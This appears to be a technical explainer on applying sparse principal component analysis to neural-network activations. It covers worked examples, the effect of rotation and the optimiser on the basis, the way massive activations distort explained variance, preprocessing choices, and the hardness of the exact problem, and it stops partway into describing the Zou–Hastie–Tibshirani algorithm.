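# Sparse principal component analysis of model activations and its cost in explained variance

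## What PCA does to activations and what a sparsity constraint adds

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many correlated measurements with a few new variables, each a weighted sum of the original measurements. It chooses the weights so that the new variables are uncorrelated and each in turn has as much variance as possible (Jolliffe and Cadima, *Principal component analysis*, 2016). Sparse PCA is a family of variants that limit each sum to a few of the measurements. This makes the sum shorter to describe but usually reduces its variance.

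The measurements here are activations. A neural network processes an input in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for one input. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each layer produces one activation per token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers often take activations from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) inside a layer, where the vector after the nonlinearity has one coordinate per neuron. They also take them from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

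Researchers applied PCA to network activations before transformers existed. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word, an early case cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Activations as a matrix

The activations of n tokens form a matrix X with one row per token and one column for each of the p coordinates. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) uses this layout for the residual stream, while Barez and colleagues put the tokens in columns, which changes only the notation. The analyst first subtracts each column's mean, so that every coordinate averages zero over the tokens. The covariance of two coordinates is then the average, over tokens, of the product of their values. It is positive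 when the two tend to be high on the same tokens and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The covariance matrix Σ = X′X/n, where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged, contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and their sum is the total variance of the activations.

A component is a direction in activation space: a vector v of p numbers whose squares sum to one. Each of those numbers is the component's loading on one coordinate. To get a token's score on the component, multiply each coordinate of its activation by the matching loading and add up the results. The scores of all tokens together form the vector Xv, and their variance is v′Σv. Divide that by the total variance and the result is the component's explained variance, the share of the total that it reproduces. (For several components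 at once, statisticians have more than one definition, and the definitions disagree when scores correlate.)

The first principal component, PC1, solves this problem:

maximise v′Σv subject to v′v = 1

Without the unit-length condition, the variance would have no maximum, since doubling v quadruples it. Maximizing the variance under this condition gives Σv = λv, so v is an eigenvector of Σ. Multiplying both sides by v′ shows that the variance of the scores is the eigenvalue λ, so PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component solves the same problem among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Software usually computes the components through the singular value decomposition, X = UDV′. In the notation of *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006), the columns of V hold the loadings, UD holds the scores, and the variance of component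 i is the square of the ith diagonal entry of D, divided by n.

The share of variance that PC1 explains can differ greatly between layers of the same model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this share for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 65,705 activations. PC1 explains 5.0% of the variance at the embedding, 21.0% at layer 1, 92.7% at layer 3 and 6.0% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies with random weights, it explains about 5% or less throughout, so training produces the concentration. Variance measures only size, so a few coordinates with enormous values can dominate it whatever they represent, and PC1's larger share at layer 3 does not make it proportionally more informative there.

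### An example with four neurons

Suppose that a layer has only four neurons, each with variance 1. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to legal text and correlate at 0.8. Neurons 3 and 4 respond to numbers and correlate at 0.6. Legal text contains a fair few numbers, so every pair across the two groups correlates at 0.3. With all variances equal to 1, correlations and covariances are the same thing, and Σ is:

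| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

The total variance is 4. PCA gives these components:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on neuron 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Loading on neuron 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.71 |
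| Loading on neuron 3 | 0.46 | −0.54 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Loading on neuron 4 | 0.46 | −0.54 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Variance (eigenvalue) | 2.308 | 1.092 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Explained variance | 57.7% | 27.3% | 10% | 5% |

PC1 is close to a plain average of all four neurons. A token from legal prose without numbers, with the activation (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 1.08. A token with (0, 0, 1.18, 1.18), perhaps from a column of figures, also scores 1.08, so PC1 alone can't distinguish the two. PC2 is positive for legal text and negative for numbers, so it is no easier to name.

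The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) isolates the legal neurons, and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) isolates the number neurons. PCA can't return this pair because the scores on the two directions correlate at 0.35, and the scores that PCA returns are always uncorrelated. It returns something like their sum and their difference instead. A much weaker correlation between the groups would still mix them in PC1. With cross-group correlations of 0.05 instead of 0.3, PC1's loadings would be (0.65, 0.65, 0.27, 0.27). So little correlation is enough because the two groups carry nearly equal variance (1.8 and 1.6).

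### Why principal components are dense and hard to name

PC3 and PC4 contain zeros only because the example is symmetric. The equation Σv = λv implies that the loading on any neuron is a weighted sum of that neuron's covariances with all the neurons, divided by λ. A loading is zero only if the terms of that sum cancel exactly. In real activations almost every pair of neurons covaries at least slightly, so an exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Zou and colleagues describe the obvious drawback of PCA as the fact that each component combines all p variables, typically with nonzero loadings. For an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons, PC1 typically has 3,072 nonzero loadings.

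A component can also be interpreted without the list, by checking which output words it favours. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) did this for the top ten components of activations in three language models. The researchers multiplied each direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens on the positive side were words of analysis, such as "reasoning" and "formally", which suggest a plausible name for that side. The negative side has no plausible name, because its words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "correct", were mixed with scraps of programming code that had no clear connection to agreement or to anything else under study.

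PCA has other problems besides dense loadings. Barez and colleagues note that it ranks directions by variance over the whole dataset, while much of what interests a researcher appears only in certain contexts and may contribute little to that total. PCA also forces its directions to be perpendicular, they add, though the underlying features may well overlap. Their survey cites benchmarks on which PCA did worse than most baselines at detecting concepts and at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. PCA did beat sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild activations from many directions, few of them active on any input) in some tests of localisation. Limiting the number of loadings shortens the list but leaves PCA's reliance on variance unchanged.

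### Allowing at most k nonzero loadings

Sparse PCA in its most direct form adds one condition:

maximise v′Σv subject to v′v = 1 and at most k nonzero loadings in v

The number of nonzero loadings is the component's cardinality. Setting k = p gives ordinary PCA. With k = 2 in the four-neuron example, there are six pairs to try. For a pair with correlation r, the best direction has equal loadings of 0.71 and variance 1 + r, which gives 1.8 for the legal pair, 1.6 for the number pair and 1.3 for each mixed pair. The best component is therefore (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), the legal direction that PCA did not return. It explains 45% of the variance, against 57.7% for PC1, so it keeps 78% of PC1's variance and can be labeled as legal. At k = 1, every neuron explains the same 25%. Trying every subset is infeasible in a layer with thousands of neurons, so practical methods use penalties and approximate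 searches.

The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in text data. *Sparse PCA* (2010) analyzes 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, using 100 words as the variables. The first three sparse components used 26, 30 and 10 words, and each kept more than 90% of the variance of the corresponding ordinary component. The short word lists showed that the first component mainly concerned politics and religion, which had been hard to see in the full list of loadings.

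Statisticians also have a second reason to want sparsity, which matters less for activations. When there are many variables relative to observations, ordinary PCA can miss the true direction of greatest variance however much data there is. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* (Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues, 2021) cites the result that the estimate of PC1 converges on the true direction only if the ratio of variables to observations shrinks to zero. This is a problem for geneticists with ten thousand genes and a hundred patients, but interpretability researchers can usually run more text through the model. The Pythia-160M figures use 65,705 activations of 768 coordinates each, a ratio of about 0.01, although tokens from the same article are far from independent observations.

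### Weights and loadings

A component has one set of coefficients for computing its score from the neurons and another for rebuilding the neurons from the score. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, call the first set weights and reserve the word "loadings" for the second. In ordinary PCA the two sets are equal. The best coefficient for rebuilding a neuron from the score is the covariance of the neuron and the score, divided by the variance of the score. For the whole vector of neurons that is Σv/λ, which equals the weight vector v because v is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ.

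A sparse v is generally not an eigenvector, so its weights no longer equal the best rebuilding coefficients. The two-neuron component (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) computes its score from neurons 1 and 2 only, but neurons 3 and 4 correlate with that score, so the best rebuilding coefficients are (0.71, 0.71, 0.24, 0.24). The short list therefore shows which neurons go into the score, but not which neurons the score predicts. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues used simulated and real data to compare methods that make the weights sparse with methods that make the rebuilding coefficients sparse. Their results suggest that sparse rebuilding coefficients are better suited to exploring structure and sparse weights to summarizing data. Zou and colleagues, whose method makes the weights sparse, call them loadings. This looser usage is convenient as long as the weights are not confused with the rebuilding coefficients.

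### Sparse loadings and sparse scores

The word "sparse" is confusing because it can describe either loadings or scores. A component has sparse loadings if it involves few neurons, while a token has sparse scores if few components have a nonzero score on it. The usual measure of sparse scores is L0, the average number of components with a nonzero score per input.

Neither property implies the other, and a single small dataset is enough to show it. The table has four tokens and four neurons, with two different pairs of components that each rebuild every activation exactly. (The directions are not scaled to unit length, to keep the numbers whole. Scaling would change the size of the scores and leave the zeros where they are.)

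| Activation | Scores on (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | Scores on (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| (−2, −2, −2, −2) | −2 and −2 | −2 and 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −1 and 1 | 0 and −1 |

The two components in the middle column each have cardinality 2, and every token uses both, so L0 is 2. The two in the right-hand column each have cardinality 4, the maximum, but every token uses only one, so L0 is 1. Both pairs fit the data perfectly, so we can't choose between them by goodness of fit.

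Whether to make the scores, the loadings or both sparse has to depend on what the researcher believes about the subject or wants from the answer. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* gives the example of a doctor studying patterns of disease. Most diseases are rare, so each patient should have few of them, and the doctor wants sparse scores. But one disease can cause many symptoms, so the doctor has no reason to want sparse loadings. For a collection of images, both may make sense, since a given object appears in few pictures and covers a small part of each.

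Fuge (2025), in *Review of Linear Unsupervised Learning*, describes sparse PCA and dictionary learning as searches for scores Z and components W whose product ZW is close to X. Sparse PCA penalizes the absolute values in W, while dictionary learning penalizes those in Z. Sparse autoencoders resemble dictionary learning in this respect because they are trained to use few active components per token, but each component can still spread over every neuron.

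### Sparsity as a proxy for purity

Interpretability researchers usually want purity, the degree to which a component stands for one nameable thing. Sparsity is an attractive proxy because it is easy to measure by counting zeros. The two-neuron component above was pure only because the example assumed pure neurons. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that this may hold even in networks with random weights. A component with a single nonzero loading is as sparse as possible, but it responds to every concept its neuron responds to. The 26-word newsgroup component is short enough to read but still covers two subjects.

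Sparse activity does not guarantee that each neuron represents a single feature. Barez and colleagues describe an activation function called SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. This made more neurons interpretable, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low values, which a later normalisation step could amplify.

The proxy can also fail in the opposite direction, when a component with a clear meaning is active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) documents such components in sparse autoencoders. Those in early layers track a token's position in the text, many in the middle layers represent concepts, and most in the final layers help control the model's output.

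## Choosing and preparing the activations

Sparse PCA produces a short list of coordinates, which is informative only if the individual coordinates are informative. Each neuron in an MLP has a definite role in the network's computation, but most coordinates of the residual stream do not. A few residual stream coordinates can also take values so large that they alone determine the result.

### Why neurons are meaningful axes

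An MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, write this out for a single neuron. Multiplying the neuron's row of the first matrix by the input gives a number x. The neuron adds g(x) times its column of the second matrix to the output, and neither step depends on the other neurons.

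Applying the nonlinearity g to each neuron separately ties the computation to the neuron axes. Suppose that two neurons have the values (1, −1) before the nonlinearity and that g is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (1, 0). If we rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons of a trained MLP therefore changes what the network computes. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. A neuron in this basis can still be polysemantic, but it is at least a real unit of the computation.

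### The axes of the residual stream

The residual stream has no comparable step. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a full weight matrix. One could therefore rotate the stream, build the opposite rotation into those matrices, and get a model with different coordinates and the same outputs. A feature would then have no reason to sit in one coordinate, and would spread over all d of them, with about 1/√d of its magnitude in each. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also says there is little reason to expect features to line up with the stream's coordinates.

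In trained transformers, some residual-stream coordinates behave differently from the rest. Tim Dettmers reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues later found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer in a model with 200 million parameters. They also measured kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails, across the coordinates of each token's activation. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

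Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause by elimination. Layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, but the heavy tails remained in a version without that dependence. Rotating a finished model hardly changed its loss, which made rounding errors in the forward pass an unlikely cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3. In the coordinates where the layers compute, the heavy tails reappeared when all layers shared one rotation but nearly vanished when each layer had its own. This left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main remaining candidate, though they blamed it only provisionally. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's own gradient history, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights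 are stored.

Later experiments strengthen the case that Adam causes the privileged basis. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a forum post on small language models, reports that the privileged basis disappears when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running averages in a rotated basis, which removed nearly all the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that Adam also gave heavier tails than gradient descent in a six-layer MLP trained on images, so the effect is not limited to transformers. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows the mechanism directly. Rotating the basis changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third of its size, while gradient descent gave the same matrix up to rounding.

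Newer models may therefore differ. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) describes Muon, an optimiser that does not favour any rotation of the weights, as the reference choice for the hidden matrices of small and medium transformers. It is less clear whether Muon-trained residual streams lack outlier coordinates. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), activation kurtosis was lower with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. But fine-tuning starts from a model whose axes are already established, so these results are weak evidence about training from scratch. Measuring the kurtosis of a model's activations is safer than guessing it from the optimiser.

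Adam makes a few axes unusual without making the axes meaningful. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams*, another forum post, describes the privileged part as a handful of fixed coordinates with different statistics from the rest. A sparse component that loads on only three of the remaining thousand or so coordinates is still hard to interpret, because an equally good model could have had entirely different coordinates. MLP neurons are therefore the natural input for sparse PCA. For the residual stream, sparse scores make more sense, because the number of components active on a token does not depend on the axes.

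### Rotation changes sparse PCA but not PCA

If R is a rotation and every activation x becomes Rx, the covariance matrix Σ becomes RΣR′, which has the same eigenvalues as Σ. The principal components therefore rotate with the data and keep their explained variance. However, the limit on nonzero loadings still applies along the coordinate axes, whichever basis the activations are written in.

The four-neuron example, with two neurons for legal text and two for numbers, shows the effect. Replace the neurons n₁ to n₄ with these rotated coordinates:

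- (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)/2, with variance 2.3
- (n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄)/2, with variance 1.1
- (n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄)/2, with variance 0.3
- (n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄)/2, with variance 0.3

The total is still 4. The explained variance of the best component is:

| | Original neurons | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Best component with k = 2 | 45% | 57.7% |
| Best component with k = 1 | 25% | 57.5% |

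Sparsity barely reduces the explained variance on the rotated axes, but the result is worse because the best single coordinate mixes the two subjects, just as PC1 did. That coordinate is half the sum of all four neurons. The legal direction still has only two nonzero loadings on the new axes, but it explains 45% of the variance, and sparse PCA now selects a mixed direction that explains more.

One can take this further and rotate the activations onto their own principal components. Each component then has a single nonzero loading and no explained variance is lost to sparsity, but the analyst learns nothing beyond what ordinary PCA already showed. A small loss of explained variance indicates simple structure only if the axes were already meaningful.

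### Massive activations

Massive activations are very large values in a few coordinates, often at a few token positions such as the first. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace them to early MLP layers and connect them to attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention whatever the text is about. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle of several models, on texts of up to 128 tokens, then refitted PCA without certain tokens. Special tokens are markers that the tokenizer adds, such as one for the beginning of a text.

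| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of PC1's dominance comes from the first token of each text. In Qwen and the two Pythia models, other positions also have massive activations, so dropping the first token barely reduces PC1's dominance.

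This dominant direction contains little information about the content of the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Average accuracy was 80.0% with GPT-2's full activations, 80.0% with PC1 removed, and 38.2% with PC1 alone. The models' predictions still depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 score with the overall average, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. Using the average score for each token's position instead brought GPT-2's loss back to 3.93.

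These results are compatible with *S2D* (2026), which reviews the work on Adam and concludes that extreme magnitudes are mostly by-products of training, not functionally necessary. A network that already has these outliers may depend on them, even though one trained in another way can do without them.

### How a high explained variance can hide a large error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of a reconstruction divided by the total variance. Split the error on each activation into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up, and so do the corresponding parts of the variance. If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

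total FVU = w × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside PC1)

Delisle and Tan applied this to sparse autoencoders with 64 active components per token. The autoencoders rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. The first term is then negligible, which leaves

FVU outside PC1 ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33. The autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance and misses 33% of everything outside a single direction. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models:

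| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

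The Qwen reconstruction has the lowest total FVU in the table but the highest FVU when PC1 is excluded. The Gemma-2-9B reconstruction has the highest total FVU.

The short formula needs checking before it is used for sparse PCA, because a sparse component may reconstruct PC1 imperfectly. If it misses just 1% of PC1's variance in Qwen, that error alone is about 0.01 of the total variance, which is about nine times all the variance outside PC1. Dividing the total FVU by 1 − w would then give an impossible-looking figure of around 900%. The full equation still holds, so the analyst should compute the two FVUs separately.

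### What this implies for the first sparse component

Delisle and Tan's findings suggest that the first sparse component may simply pick the coordinates with massive activations, though they did not fit sparse PCA themselves. Massive activations occupy only a few coordinates, so limiting the number of loadings does not exclude them.

If 768 coordinates each have variance 1, and one of them also jumps to 1,000 on the first token of every 100-token text, the jump adds 1,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9,900 to that coordinate's variance. The coordinate then accounts for 93% of the total variance. Sparse PCA with k = 1 selects it and explains 93% of the variance with a single loading, even though the component detects only the start of a text.

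The measurements above come from the residual stream and do not establish how large the problem is among MLP neurons. Computing PC1's share of the variance there and listing the tokens with the highest PC1 scores will usually reveal it.

### Which tokens to exclude

Padding, which only fills short texts up to a common length, should always go. Dropping the first position and the special tokens is the next step, and for GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B it is enough to bring PC1's share below 15%. The analyst should drop these tokens after running the model, not before. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its beginning-of-text marker, PC1 still had 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position. (Gemma-2-2B went the other way: without the marker, PC1's share was only 9% from the start.)

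If massive activations also occur elsewhere, the analyst can filter by length. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing all activations more than five times the median length discarded 0.8% of the tokens at layer 18 and reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.1% to 2.5%. The analyst has to check the cutoff against the data, however. At layer 30, a limit of ten times the median worked about as well as five, but a limit of twenty removed nothing and left PC1 with 75% of the variance.

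Excluding tokens means the results no longer apply to them. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder without the activations with the largest norms. On ordinary tokens its FVU was 0.093, marginally better than the standard version's 0.094. On all tokens it was 3.53, an error more than three times the variance. Reports of explained variance should therefore state which tokens they cover.

### Centring

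Without centring, PCA maximises the average squared score instead of the variance, and the first component tends to point towards the mean activation. Centring removes the mean but does not deal with massive activations, which vary strongly between tokens. After Delisle and Tan centred the activations of Pythia-1.4B, the first component was still nearly parallel to the mean they had subtracted, with a cosine of 0.949.

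The analyst should compute the mean from the tokens that remain after exclusion. In the example with 768 coordinates, the jumps on the first tokens raise the outlier coordinate's mean to about 10. If the analyst subtracts that mean and then drops the first tokens, the remaining tokens will average about −10 on this coordinate. The coordinate's mean square will be about 101 instead of 1, and an analysis that assumes centred data will treat the offset as variance.

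Analysts can also centre activations within groups to study a narrower question. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, placed the names of days and months in a set of carrier sentences and subtracted each sentence's mean. This removes what the names in a sentence have in common and leaves their differences. In the language model Mistral-7B, plots of the leading principal components then showed the days and months arranged in rings. The same approach would suit a sparse PCA of how neurons distinguish members of a category, but its explained variance would measure only variation within sentences.

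### Covariance or correlation matrix

PCA on the covariance matrix gives each neuron a weight that depends on its variance. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation first gives every neuron variance 1 and turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. The difference is clearest at k = 1, where sparse PCA on the covariance matrix selects the neuron with the largest variance, while on the correlation matrix all neurons tie.

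The covariance matrix suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the layer's actual activations, because it keeps errors on their original scale. The correlation matrix is better for finding neurons that are active together, because neurons with generally large outputs can't dominate a group with smaller ones. The two explained variances are shares of different totals, so they are not comparable.

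Using correlations does not solve the problem of massive activations. In the example above, the outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of about 100. Dividing by it shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation to about 0.01, so most of the remaining variation comes from the jump. If a second coordinate jumps on the same tokens, the two will correlate almost perfectly and look like an excellent sparse component. Standardising also magnifies neurons that are rarely active. A neuron with the value 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere has a standard deviation of 0.01, so standardising raises its active value to about 100. An analyst who uses correlations should first exclude the massive activations and set a minimum activity for neurons.

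Another option is to scale the rows. Lee and Vijayan divided each residual-stream activation by its length before centring the columns, because the lengths have no upper limit. Each token then counts equally, and in the 768-coordinate example the first tokens, 1% of the data, could contribute only about 1% of the variance. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders use a similar normalisation. Delisle and Tan found that for one of these autoencoders, the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times in the normalised units. After scaling, the components no longer describe how large an activation was, so rebuilding the original requires storing its length separately.

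Whitening is too strong a rescaling here because it gives all directions equal variance, which leaves PCA no direction of greatest variance to find. The version that Delisle and Tan tested also expresses the activations in principal-component coordinates, so a short list of loadings would no longer be a list of neurons.

### Removing PC1

The analyst can also keep all the tokens and remove the dominant direction. This means replacing each centred activation x with x − (v′x)v, where v is PC1. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on what was left and added the PC1 part back before returning the activations to the model. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models, and in the affected models the most important components became more consistent between training runs. The method is most useful for models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, where excluding the first position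 does not work.

Subtracting the first principal component (PC1) suits sparse PCA less well than it suits autoencoders. Because PC1 is dense, subtracting it slightly changes every column of the data. A later component with four nonzero loadings then uses four adjusted neurons, and each adjustment depends on the whole layer. If massive activations are confined to a few tokens, excluding those tokens is better because it leaves the remaining activations unchanged.

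There is also no reason to remove PC1 routinely. At the last block of Pythia-1.4B, it explains only 11% of the variance, and removing it did not improve consistency. When its share is that low, PC1 may well be a component the researcher wants to interpret.

### Number and variety of texts

A dominant PC1 is easy to estimate. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations for it, compared with five million to train their autoencoders. But the covariance matrix of a layer with 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million distinct entries, and the entries for rarely active neurons are the least certain. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 is active about ten times in 100,000 tokens, perhaps all in the same article. Adding more articles will therefore help more than taking longer excerpts from the same ones, and the test data should consist of whole articles not used in the fit.

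The variety of the text also affects the explained variance. Lee and Vijayan used 200 prompts for each of six tasks, such as finding antonyms. Every prompt had five solved examples and a question in the same layout. Thirty principal components explained 40–90% of the variance in models whose activations have roughly 5,000 coordinates. Delisle and Tan fitted PCA to activations from Wikipedia text and found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, 64 components beyond PC1 explained only 31% of the variance left after removing PC1. The two studies prepared their activations differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Lee and Vijayan's repetitive prompts very likely made their activations easier to summarise.

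The length of the excerpts can also affect how much variance PC1 explains. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 87.6% of the variance with 128-token excerpts, 66.6% with 512-token excerpts, and 33.0% with 2,049-token excerpts. First positions make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer excerpts, so the massive activations at those positions contribute less to the total variance.

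## Fitting components that load on few neurons

The exact problem for one component is to maximise v′Σv over unit vectors v with at most k nonzero loadings. The hard part is choosing which k neurons to use. Once they are fixed, the best loadings are the leading eigenvector of the k × k block of Σ for those neurons, which a computer finds almost instantly. A layer with 3,072 neurons has 4.7 million pairs, so a program can try them all at k = 2, but at k = 10 there are about 2 × 10²⁸ sets, which is too many to try.

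### Why the exact problem is hard

*NP-Hardness and Inapproximability of Sparse PCA* (Magdon-Ismail, 2015) gives a short proof that sparse PCA is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains K points that are all linked to one another.

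Write the network as a matrix S, with a 1 where two points are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Use S in place of Σ and set k = K. If K points are all linked, the largest eigenvalue of their block is K − 1, and if even one link is missing it is smaller. A unit vector with at most K nonzero entries can therefore reach v′Sv = K − 1 only if the network contains a clique of that size, so a fast solver for sparse PCA would also be a fast solver for cliques. (S has zeros on its diagonal, so it isn't a covariance matrix. Adding the same large number to every diagonal entry turns it into one and raises v′Sv by that number for every unit vector, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

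Good approximations are hard to guarantee too. Ten fully linked points give an eigenvalue of 9, and removing one link lowers it only to 8.82, so a method that always came within 2% of the optimum for such matrices would also settle the clique question. *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (Chan, Papailiopoulos and Rubinstein, 2015) gives a fast algorithm that always reaches at least the optimum divided by the cube root of the number of variables. For 3,072 neurons, that guarantees only about 7% of the optimum, which is too little to be useful in practice.

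These are worst-case results, and the problem may be much easier for the covariance matrix of a real layer. In practice, fast methods usually provide no way to tell whether they have found the best component. Bertsimas, Cory-Wright and Pauphilet (2020), in *Solving Large-Scale Sparse PCA to Certifiable (Near) Optimality*, cite a comparison of seven fast methods on 14 problems in which no method found the optimum every time.

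### SCoTLASS: limiting the sum of the loadings

In 2003, Jolliffe, Trendafilov and Uddin replaced the limit on the number of loadings with a limit on their total size. They called the method SCoTLASS, after the lasso, a regression technique that uses the same device. Its first component solves

maximise v′Σv subject to v′v = 1 and |v₁| + … + |vₚ| ≤ t

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of v. A unit vector with a single nonzero loading has an L1 norm of 1, and one with k equal nonzero loadings has an L1 norm of √k. Lowering t from √p towards 1 therefore pushes the solution from dense to sparse. Later components solve the same problem but must also be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

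A unit vector with k nonzero loadings has an L1 norm of at most √k, so SCoTLASS with t = √k allows every vector that the exact problem allows and some less sparse ones. Its optimum is therefore at least as high, and Bertsimas and colleagues cite a proof that it is less than four times as high. However, this version is also NP-hard, and a numerical search can stop at a local optimum.

In the four-neuron example, with two neurons for legal text and two for numbers, the SCoTLASS solution at t = √2 is the legal direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). At t = 1.6, it is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which has a variance of 1.96 and no zeros. The analyst therefore controls the cardinality only indirectly, through t.

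### Sparse PCA as a regression

Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani turned the problem into a series of regressions, for which efficient software already existed. Their method fits d components together:

minimise ‖X − XBA′‖² + λ₂‖B‖² + λ₁|B|₁ subject to A′A = I

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and |B|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of B. Each column of B holds the sparse weights that compute one component's scores from the neurons, and A rebuilds the neurons from those scores. The combination of a squared penalty and an absolute penalty is known as the elastic net. (The original version allows a different λ₁ for each component.) The algorithm alternates between the two matrices:

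1. Set A to the loadings of the first d ordinary principal components.
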